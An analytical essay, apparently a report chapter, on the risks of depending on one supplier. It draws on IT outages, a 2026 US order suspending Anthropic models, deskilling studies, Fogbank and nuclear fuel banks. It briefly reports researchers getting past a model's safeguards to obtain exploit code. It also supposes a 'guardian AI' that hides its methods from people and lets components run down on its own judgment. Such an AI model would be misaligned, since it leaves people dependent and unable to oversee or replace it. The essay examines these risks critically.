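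The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, together lost $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its loss at around $500 million. In 2025 Jeffrey Tully and colleagues reported signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could observe from outside. Nobody has a good estimate of how many patients suffered as a result.

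Few customers left CrowdStrike, which reported in the following quarters that it was keeping about 97 per cent of its existing subscription revenue. Some customers may have been satisfied with how it handled the failure, and the company also offered free products to those who stayed. Many had multi-year contracts, and replacing security software on thousands of computers is slow and risky.

The American company Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, speeding it up and filtering out attacks. On 18 November 2025 its engineers changed the permissions on a database, which then produced duplicate entries for a file that Cloudflare uses to tell people from bots. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that carries the traffic, and the software crashed throughout the network. Engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept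 recovering and failing as good and bad versions of the file alternated. Most traffic was flowing after about three hours, and everything worked again after nearly six.

ChatGPT and Claude both became unavailable to many users during the outage, although OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors. People who used one as a backup for the other could have lost both. Some website owners could not route their traffic around Cloudflare, because the login page for changing their settings relied on a Cloudflare service that had failed. No reliable figure exists for the total losses.

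CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both sell protection, which often has to reach every customer quickly. CrowdStrike's update was meant to detect a new method of attack. Cloudflare had a second, shorter outage on 5 December 2025, while its engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw. Testing a change on a few customers first is safer, but it leaves the rest exposed for longer. A guardian AI responding to a new danger would face the same choice, and its good intentions would give it a strong reason to hurry.

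Both companies recovered within days because their engineers understood the systems and could restore an earlier version. Technicians who had never worked for CrowdStrike could also repair a crashed computer by following a page of instructions. A guardian that was still working might fix a fault in its products in a similar way, but if the fault were in the guardian itself, nobody else would be able to write the instructions.

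### Two AI models withdrawn by government order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

At 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from two of its models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, so it switched off both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

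According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June. The public could use Fable again from 1 July.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons at the time. The legal basis was most likely a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Officials had often used this power to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China, but never for anything as broad as barring all foreigners worldwide from a product already on sale.

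The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose the controls but accept that there was an argument for them. If the safeguards on such a model failed, a hostile user could gain a real advantage against banks or power grids.

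Anthropic replied that the danger was minor. When it tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same attack code. It argued that no company can make a model impossible to misuse, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and most of the public details come from the company, though outsiders could check its claim about other models by repeating the test.

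The two sides negotiated a settlement, which Bove (2026) called a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. As The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports, Anthropic agreed to search for security problems itself, to work on standards for later models and to tell officials about malicious use. It also added a filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also stops more harmless programming requests, so customers, who had no part in the talks, got back a slightly more restrictive product.

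Nobody has published a measurement of the harm. It was probably small, because customers had only had Fable for three days when it disappeared. Hardly anyone could have come to depend on it by 12 June, though Graylin and Rosenwasser write that hundreds of millions of users had built dependencies on the service. Their claim may be true of AI services in general. Those who had started using Fable could go back to Anthropic's earlier models or try a competitor's.

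The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence of how bad a total loss of AI would be. Customers had substitutes, rival companies knew how to build similar models, and the supplier needed its customers and worked to get them back. A guardian's customers might have none of these advantages.

The episode is much better evidence about who can stop a supply. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers and thought the order was a mistake, but it obeyed within hours, even though the government did not own the company or run its computers. In the Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic, officials worried instead that the supplier itself might restrict its product. If a guardian obeyed the law, any government with authority over it could interrupt deliveries with a similar order.

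The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans also lost access to the models because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. It also covered the company's foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading AI companies are foreign-born, but many of them will have become American citizens, so the order would have affected a smaller share. A similar order could still prevent some of the engineers best able to repair a dangerous system from working on it.

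Using a second company as well would not have guaranteed access to the newest models. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* reports that about twenty partners had exclusive use of it from 26 June, and other customers waited 12 days. For several days at the end of June, most customers could use neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's latest model. The two companies had separate staff, designs and owners, but both answered to the same government, which was therefore a possible common cause of failure.

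### Looking for AI that no other country can switch off

The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised that customers could use it across any border. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promised advanced AI "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to the order. The advertising may well have been a response, but developing a model usually takes months, so work on the models must have started before the order.

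An organisation that stores an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it whatever the developer or a foreign government does. The model will not wear out, unlike the component in the medicine example. But running a large model takes skilled staff, a lot of electricity and expensive chips, which may come from a country that can restrict their export. An old copy also gradually falls behind the best available models.

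Several governments have gone further and built national models. The models of Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Rio all use Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These governments still rely on a foreign supplier for improvements, but if it refused to provide them, they would have a working model that slowly became outdated. They would have years to find an alternative, whereas Fable's users had no warning.

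Britain's response has been unusually well documented, partly because its government had chosen to rely on agreements with foreign companies. In October 2025 the minister Patrick Vallance told Parliament that memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere would help ensure "resilient access" to their models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In February 2026 another minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged that American companies provided most of the leading models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By April the technology department, DSIT (2026), had announced that the government wanted more control and leverage over AI.

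The June order exposed the weakness of those agreements, since a memorandum with Anthropic could not help when the company had to obey the US government. A House of Commons committee concluded in July that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The government had announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, but the committee was worried about models, and owning computers does not give a country a leading model to run on them. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (2026) argued that Britain should respond by fixing funding for its start-ups and building more of the technology itself.

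In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to leading AI models would do to Britain's economy and security. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), a company blog post that summarises the story, says that officials expected to finish the assessment within weeks. Ministers' statements to Parliament are official sources on Britain's exposure to such a loss, but they do not estimate its cost. In one, quoted by the UK Defence Journal, the defence minister Luke Pollard addressed the concentration of AI development in a few overseas jurisdictions, which the government considers a possible risk to Britain's security and freedom of action.

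According to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, the June order intensified a debate over whether access to leading models is a matter of national resilience or can be left to the market. An economy that barely used AI would lose almost nothing if its access were cut off, but Britain's losses would grow as its businesses and public services adopted more of it.

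The losses could be greatest in computer security. Both attackers and defenders increasingly use advanced AI, according to a white paper described in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). If a government order took the best models away from British defenders, attackers with other models could continue.

It is unclear how much independence a country of Britain's size could achieve. *Locked in*, by the British think tank IPPR, reports that the United States has also asked AI companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests them for dangers. Without early access, a country is less able to judge the models it relies on. But developing a leading model at home would cost far more than storing a foreign one, and the result might still be worse.

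Keeping a stored copy of a model is the cheapest protection against being cut off, but it would be the hardest to reconcile with a guardian AI. A stored copy of the guardian would contain the method for making the plague as well as the medicine, and its owner could run it without supervision. Anthropic could withdraw Fable worldwide in an evening, but no company or government can recall the copies of GLM-5.2 already downloaded.

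## Studies of what people can do when a tool is taken away

Users of Claude Fable 5 lost it too soon to have forgotten how to work without it, but people who had relied on a guardian AI for decades might well have forgotten. Researchers have started to test how people perform after losing an AI tool, though their studies so far cover only minutes or months.

### Pupils, programmers and students

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which involved nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised problems and then sat an exam with no books or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbooks, some used a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and the rest used a tutor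 with safeguards. This tutor had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and it gave hints instead of answers.

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the textbook group in practice but 17 per cent lower in the mathematics exam. They did not think they had learned less. Pupils with the safeguarded tutor scored 127 per cent higher than the textbook group in practice and about the same in the exam, so the safeguards prevented the harm but the tutor did not improve exam results.

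The ordinary chatbot answered correctly only about half the time. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, examined whether these errors had misled the pupils and concluded that the main problem was pupils asking for solutions instead of working them out. Because the exam came straight after practice, the experiment shows that pupils learned less, not that they forgot mathematics they already knew.

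Later trials have given mixed results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials in which 1,222 adults recruited online worked on fractions or reading questions. Some could use GPT-5 for most of a session of about 13 to 15 minutes, then lost it without warning for the last three questions. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of AI and human skills, describes a trial in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, with or without AI, then took a quiz.

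*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found a benefit instead. The researchers gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About 70 per cent of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another a week later.

The table compares the unaided scores of people who had worked with AI and people who had worked without it. The last column shows the difference divided by the standard deviation (a measure of the spread of scores), so that different tests can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

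| Participants | When tested | Never had AI | Had used AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1,000 pupils, ordinary chatbot | Same session | 32% | 27% | −0.19 |
| 305 adults, fractions | At once | 74% | 57% | −0.45 |
| 585 adults, fractions | At once | 77% | 71% | −0.20 |
| 168 adults, reading | At once | 89% | 76% | −0.42 |
| 52 developers | After the task | 67% | 50% | −0.74 |
| 211 undergraduates | At once | 56.3% | 63.5% | +0.28 |
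| The same undergraduates | A week later | 50.0% | 53.9% | +0.21 |

The first fractions trial probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak participants mostly from the group without AI, because the other group could get answers from GPT-5. The second trial used a test beforehand instead, and the effect fell by more than half. Participants also earned the same whether or not they answered correctly, so some may have lost patience rather than ability. Engineers trying to restart a medicine factory would have much stronger reasons to persist.

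Much of the disagreement seems to come from how people used the AI. In the second fractions trial, people who mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. Among the undergraduates, those who had AI write their essays lost their advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. But these people chose how to use the tool, and keener learners may have preferred hints. The Turkish experiment is better evidence because the researchers decided which pupils got hints.

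What people already know may matter too. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by David Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. But in another randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), even less-educated adults kept a modest part of their gains after losing the AI, and neither education group did worse.

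Very few of these trials tested people more than a few days later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes one exception. André Barcaui gave 120 participants a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across a population, because the experiments are small and the large records of AI use do not include tests of what users can do alone.

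A guardian could be an excellent tutor in harmless subjects. In hazardous ones, it would have to behave more like the ordinary chatbot and give people the result without making them work for it. It would also have to hide the steps behind the result, whereas the Turkish pupils could read the chatbot's steps.

### Doctors before and after AI

Most of the evidence on trained people, as opposed to pupils, comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor checks the bowel for growths that might become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the centres had the tool, they used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations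 done without AI before and after its introduction.

In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined without AI. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they could not tell whether the doctors were hurrying. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if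 those rates had been unusually high by chance.

Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than before they had the tool. They may have become less watchful, and the AI may have made up only part of the loss. Or the patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the detection rate with or without the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the average number of adenomas found per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had lost skill.

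In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Three of the original researchers replied that they designed their study to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

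A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI period, 26.7 per cent during it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent, but once adjusted for differences between patients, their final rate was no better than their first.

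The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using the tool. But three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, and all seven were gaining experience throughout, which could hide a loss.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a more reliable test in which teams are given a tool in random order, then assessed without it under controlled conditions. This would help separate lost skill from changes in patients or effort, but nobody has yet run such a test for long enough to represent a career.

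Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble noticing failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. If this pattern is general, people who had to replace a guardian might keep their practical skills longer than their ability to diagnose faults.

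### Four days without language models

For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the university KAIST asked ten heavy users in South Korea to do without language models for four working days. They had the participants write at least five diary entries a day and interviewed them afterwards. Most participants were university students, and the others included a junior software developer, an English teacher and a DJ.

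The participants found ordinary web searches tiring and disliked asking other people for help. They postponed some tasks and did others to a lower standard. Several understood their work better when they did it themselves, and felt it was more their own. The developer admitted being unable to "even catch a bug". One undergraduate had never completed a coding task without ChatGPT and would not have joined the study if one had been due that week.

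Ten self-reports can show that such experiences occur, but not how common they are. The researchers chose people who depended heavily on language models, so little can be inferred about typical users. They had no comparison group and did not measure the quality of anyone's work. All ten participants thought language models had impeded their skills, but they could be wrong, as the Turkish pupils were about AI's effect on their learning. Even if the ten had been a random sample of heavy users, their unanimity would be compatible with as few as about three quarters of such users holding this view.

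Participants could also put off their hardest work for the four days until the study ended, whereas people cut off from a guardian would not know when, or whether, it would return.

### Remaking a secret material

A workforce can lose knowledge as its members retire, even if none of them forgets anything. The best-known example is Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 nuclear warhead, which American submarines carry. A government plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank until 1989. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish the W76 and found that it needed more Fogbank.

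According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, the agency responsible for the warheads had kept few records of how to make Fogbank, and almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. The agency considered a substitute but was confident that it could make the original, because it had done so before. It built a new plant and reconstructed the process, but the new material had problems.

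According to a 2009 article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, the problem arose because modern cleaning methods removed an essential impurity that had been present in one of the original ingredients. The workers who first made Fogbank did not know the impurity mattered, so better records of what they knew might not have mentioned it.

The plant succeeded in 2008, about eight years after the decision to refurbish the warhead. The production problems delayed the programme by at least a year and added about $69 million to its costs. Planning and construction took up much of the remaining time, so the case does not show that rediscovery alone takes eight years.

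The engineers also had advantages that a guardian's customers might lack. They had some of the old records, they could examine old Fogbank as a reference, and their country had thousands of other weapons scientists. They also had to recover only one material, while the rest of the economy worked normally.

### Tasmania and the number of people who practise a skill

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that a whole society can lose technology if too few people practise it. His example, in a 2004 paper, is Tasmania, which rising seas separated from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there, with only a couple of dozen kinds of tool, far fewer than people on the mainland had. Excavations show that Tasmanians had once made bone tools and eaten a lot of fish, but had stopped doing both by about 3,500 years ago.

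In Henrich's model, everyone in a group of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or invention. In each generation, average skill changes by

β(ln N + 0.577) − α

Here α measures how much skill a typical learner fails to pick up, and β measures how much learners vary. A larger group is more likely to include somebody who improves on the original. Skill holds steady or grows only if N is at least

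e^(α/β − 0.577)

Harder skills have a higher ratio of α to β. Maintaining a skill takes about 1,700 people at a ratio of 8 and about 4,600 at a ratio of 9. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep a skill with a ratio of 8 but gradually lose one with a ratio of 9, without anyone choosing to abandon it.

Archaeologists and anthropologists have raised several objections. The excavations are good evidence that Tasmanians lost bone tools and fishing, but some of the other mainland tools probably appeared there after the seas rose, so Tasmanians probably never had them. People may also have given up fishing because seals and other foods gave them more for their effort. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' environment and way of life affect their tools more than population size does. Krist Vaesen and colleagues concluded in 2016 that the evidence for a link between population size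 and complex technology was weak. Tasmanians also lived successfully with their simpler tools for thousands of years, until British colonisation devastated them.

The Tasmanian case is therefore uncertain evidence that isolation destroys technology. The model is still a useful warning about skills people learn mainly by watching experts. If a guardian did nearly all the chemistry, only a few hundred of the world's billions of people might still practise some branches of it. Books and videos would slow the loss, but they would leave out anything the experts did not know they were doing, as happened with Fogbank.

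### Lost knowledge and knowledge nobody had

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill someone already had, as can happen when doctors stop practising. It notes that restoring the lost practice is, in principle, a simple remedy. The term doesn't apply to the undergraduate who had only ever written code with ChatGPT and so had no skill to lose.

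Practice works partly because relearning is usually faster than learning. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured the difference in 1885, using himself as the only subject and lists of meaningless syllables as the material:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) ÷ time to learn

After a month, relearning the material still took him about a fifth less time than learning it originally had. Someone who has never learned the material saves nothing. If nobody has ever known it, there is no teacher or textbook either, so learning it takes as long as discovering it.

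| Case | What people still have | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor out of practice | Most of the skill | Practise |
| A student who has always used AI | Teachers and textbooks | Learn |
| Fogbank | Samples, some records, related experts | Reconstruct the process |
| A guardian's medicine | Samples, perhaps some older biology | Discover the science and the process |

Under products-only release, most new technology would belong in the last row. Retraining could bring biologists back to the level their profession had reached before the guardian took over, but it could not teach them what the guardian had withheld. In the medicine example, even if a government recalled every retired biologist, it would still have nobody who could make the component.

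People would also need their old skills to make the new discoveries, so they might have to retrain before they could start.

The problem would grow with time. A year after the guardian started work, nearly everything in a hospital would still be based on science that humans had published, but after fifty years much of it might not be.

### Skills that people relearned or never missed

Earlier technologies give some reason for optimism. In 2003, Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies of calculators in schools and found no sign that they hindered the development of mathematical skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts the colonoscopy study with a large body of reassuring evidence about previous technologies. But schools still taught arithmetic when calculators arrived, whereas a guardian would keep some subjects out of schools altogether.

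People have also revived skills they had abandoned. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006 and brought it back in 2015, partly because of worries that an enemy could disable satellite navigation. The academy could resume teaching it quickly because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped.

People sometimes recover lost skills without teachers. In the 20th century, archaeologists such as Don Crabtree used trial and error to work out how to make prehistoric stone tools, comparing their results with ancient ones. This is encouraging for anyone who has a guardian's products but not its methods, since a sample shows that the product can be made and gives researchers something to test against. But Crabtree experimented for decades with the Folsom point, an ancient American spearhead, and it is much easier to tell how a stone tool was made than a drug produced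 inside sealed equipment. It is also easier to list the skills people recovered than those they tried and failed to recover.

Most lost skills are never missed. Hardly anyone can now make a wooden wheel or calculate with a slide rule, and nearly everyone is better off with what replaced them. If society had kept every old skill in use, it would have had fewer people to develop new ones. An advocate of a guardian could reasonably say the same about much of the science it would make unnecessary.

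Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a civilisation can recover without recreating the technologies it had before. After losing the guardian, people could return to methods already recorded in libraries for food, clean water and common infections, if enough of them could still use those methods and the population had not outgrown what those methods could support.

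## Arrangements meant to make dependence on one supplier safer

People can also prepare before they lose a supplier. The most ambitious plan for doing so dates from the first months of the atomic age.

### One authority for all dangerous atomic work

In January 1946 a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson asked five consultants how countries could use atomic energy without racing one another to build bombs. David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity agency, chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. About seven weeks later, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

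The Authority would control the world's uranium and run every enrichment plant, every reactor that made plutonium and all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do everything else under licence. They would lease uranium-235 and plutonium in "denatured" form, which would work in a reactor but could not be made to work in a bomb by any known method unless the denaturant was removed. Removing it would take a complex plant. The consultants thought a country that seized the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons.

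This resembles products-only release, but the Authority would not have relied on keeping outsiders ignorant. Barnard and colleagues wanted outside experts to take part even in the dangerous work and expected the knowledge to spread widely. They could accept this because nobody can make an atomic bomb without uranium or thorium, and a secret bomb programme needs mines and huge plants that are hard to hide. A guardian AI could use the same method wherever a danger depends on a scarce material, but not for a plague that a small team could make from ordinary laboratory supplies.

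The consultants also planned for the possibility that the Authority might collapse or a country might seize the plants on its territory. They did not expect guards to prevent a seizure, so the charter would spread plants and stockpiles among nations. A country that seized its share would then gain no advantage over others with similar plants. The Authority would also keep its stocks of bomb material as small as it sensibly could.

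Spreading the plants would have prevented any single accident or hostile government from stopping all production. It would also have given each host some bargaining power, because a host could take over its plant as a last resort. But if the Authority had collapsed, every host would have been left with the means to make bombs. To follow the 1946 plan in the medicine example, the guardian would have to spread the plants that make the component as well as the factories that use it, and the secret could leak from any of those plants.

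Denaturing soon attracted doubts. The State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) records that leading scientists from the bomb project met within weeks to assess how much safety it gave. Barnard and colleagues had themselves warned that new methods might make denatured material usable in weapons. They were right about plutonium. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made from reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a lot of the isotope that was supposed to spoil it. A guardian could be similarly wrong in believing that nobody could reverse-engineer a product. Leasing its products would at least give it the right to ask for them back.

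### Why nobody tried it

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch accepted most of it but added punishments for violators that no country could veto. Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that countries would ban atomic weapons first and agree on controls afterward. Neither side changed its position. In December the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block them in the Security Council.

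Some contemporaries blamed Baruch. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* complained that a country willing to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too. But softer terms might not have helped. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that in August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko later felt certain that Stalin would never have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American bombs either. The plan let the United States keep making bombs for an unspecified time after the Authority opened. *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission* adds that Soviet leaders saw the veto as protection against a usually hostile majority.

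The plan therefore failed over who would control the monopoly and who would disarm first, and its technical design was never tested. A guardian AI would raise both problems again. Countries that did not control it would have to give up their own research while its builders were still ahead, in return for the builders' promise to share control later.

### A bank for reactor fuel

One part of the 1946 scheme survives on a small scale. The IAEA keeps 90 tonnes of ordinary reactor fuel, which is too dilute to explode, as uranium hexafluoride at a metallurgical plant in Kazakhstan. The agency's board approved this fuel bank in 2010, and it opened in October 2019. The stock is typically enough for one fuel load of one large reactor, and the world has more than 400 reactors. Donors gave $150 million, which The Times of Central Asia reports should cover 20 years of operation.

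A country can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted the fuel supply to a power station and the country has failed to find fuel anywhere else. It must also have a comprehensive inspection agreement with the IAEA, a recent finding that it has not diverted declared nuclear material, and no inspection dispute before the agency's board. It pays the full cost of restocking the bank and may not enrich the fuel further without permission.

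Someone has to decide whether a country meets these conditions. Pierre Goldschmidt's *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* (2009) criticised an early draft that covered only disruptions with no technical or commercial cause. The IAEA's director general would have had to judge the cause without knowing what the fuel contracts said, while the arbitrators who normally settle such disputes can take months or years. Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's inspection department, also thought the draft too lenient, because a country could qualify while inspectors still had unanswered questions about undeclared nuclear work. Stricter conditions make it safer to supply the fuel, but they also exclude some of the countries most likely to lose their usual supply for political reasons.

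No country had requested fuel from the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank when The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* appeared. An IAEA team inspected the site in September 2025 and was pleased with how the bank was working, according to Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025). The lack of requests may mean that the market has kept countries supplied, that the countries that had trouble getting fuel did not qualify, or that suppliers see no point in cutting off a customer that has a reserve.

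Ordinary stocks of uranium have mattered far more. The IAEA's *Global Status of Front End Nuclear Fuel Cycle Inventories in 2023* reports that stored uranium made up for a shortfall in mining between 1990 and 2013, at times supplying close to half of what civilian reactors needed. Much of it was left over from military programmes, so this reserve existed largely by accident.

The fuel bank helps a single customer whose supplier withholds fuel, but it is much too small to replace a supplier that serves the whole world. It does not reduce lock-in and may slightly increase it, since one of its purposes, as the donor NTI (2019) explains, is to spare countries from building their own enrichment plants. The bank spreads no enrichment technology, but making its fuel takes more than half the work of making bomb-grade uranium, so a country that stole the fuel would have a head start on making a bomb.

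A similar bank for the guardian's medicine would have to be free to release doses without the guardian's permission. According to the Arms Control Association (2015), the IAEA held that its own bank could be credible only if releases did not need the consent of the country that had supplied the uranium.

### Covering a three-year gap

Suppose that warehouses hold two years of the medicine, and that human scientists have kept more of the older biology than in the original example. They could restore production in five years, spending three on rediscovering the science and two on building equipment. Deliveries stop without warning, just as the factory's last component fails. The time patients spend without medicine is then

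years uncovered = rebuilding time − stock − notice

or 5 − 2 − 0 = 3. Each remedy changes a different part of this sum.

| Remedy | Effect | Years uncovered | Does it spread dangerous knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3 | No |
| Three more years of doses | Stock rises to 5 years | 0 | No |
| A spare component that lasts three years | The factory keeps running | 0 | No |
| Plans in escrow, released at once | Rebuilding takes 2 years | 0 | Yes |
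| Plans in escrow, released after a year's dispute | Rebuilding takes 3 years | 1 | Yes |
| Three years' notice | Work starts while deliveries continue | 0 after a planned withdrawal, 3 after a breakdown | Only once people rediscover it |
| An older drug kept in production | Four in five patients survive the gap | 3 | No |
| A second AI that needs a year to start production | Rebuilding takes 1 year | 0 | Yes |

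The zeros depend on favourable assumptions. If rebuilding took ten years instead of five, an extra three years of doses would still leave patients without medicine for five years.

### Stocks and goods that last

Governments already require stocks of many essentials. Most members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil equal to at least 90 days of net imports, under a rule that followed the oil embargo of 1973–74. Switzerland makes companies keep several months' supply of basic foods, fuels and medicines. These reserves are suited to temporary interruptions, and none would last close to five years.

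Shelf life limits how much medicine is worth stockpiling. Even a warehouse that always ships its oldest doses first cannot hold more years of usable supply than a dose lasts. If the medicine keeps for three years, a stockpile can cover at most three of the five years, however much the government spends. Spare components may keep longer than doses, which would make them better to store.

Rationing can make a stock of medicine last longer, but only by leaving some patients untreated. A stock that would treat everyone for two years could instead treat two in five patients for the full five years. If officials treat everybody and the guardian is still away when the stock runs out, nearly all the patients die in the third year. If they treat only two in five, those patients live and the rest die within months. Treating everybody is right only if the guardian will be back within two years, and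 officials would have to choose without knowing whether it will.

A stockpile must also come from the provider, which could refuse to supply more than people currently use if it wanted to keep its leverage. It might also prefer to supply goods that wear out. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist who sells durable goods ends up competing with the ones it has already sold, and can avoid this by leasing them or making them less durable. In the 1920s, the largest light-bulb makers agreed to limit their bulbs to about 1,000 hours and fined participants whose bulbs lasted longer, although shorter-lived bulbs gave more light for the same electricity.

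A well-meaning guardian might make goods that wear out, for safety rather than profit. If it discovered that a machine could be misused, it could let a one-year component run down without replacing it. A machine that ran unaided for thirty years would be as hard to recall as a downloaded open-weight model. Even a component that lasts three years helps users little if the supply stops in its final week, so the table assumes they have an unused spare.

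While they last, stocks and durable goods help against breakdowns, refusals and hard bargaining, but not against lock-in.

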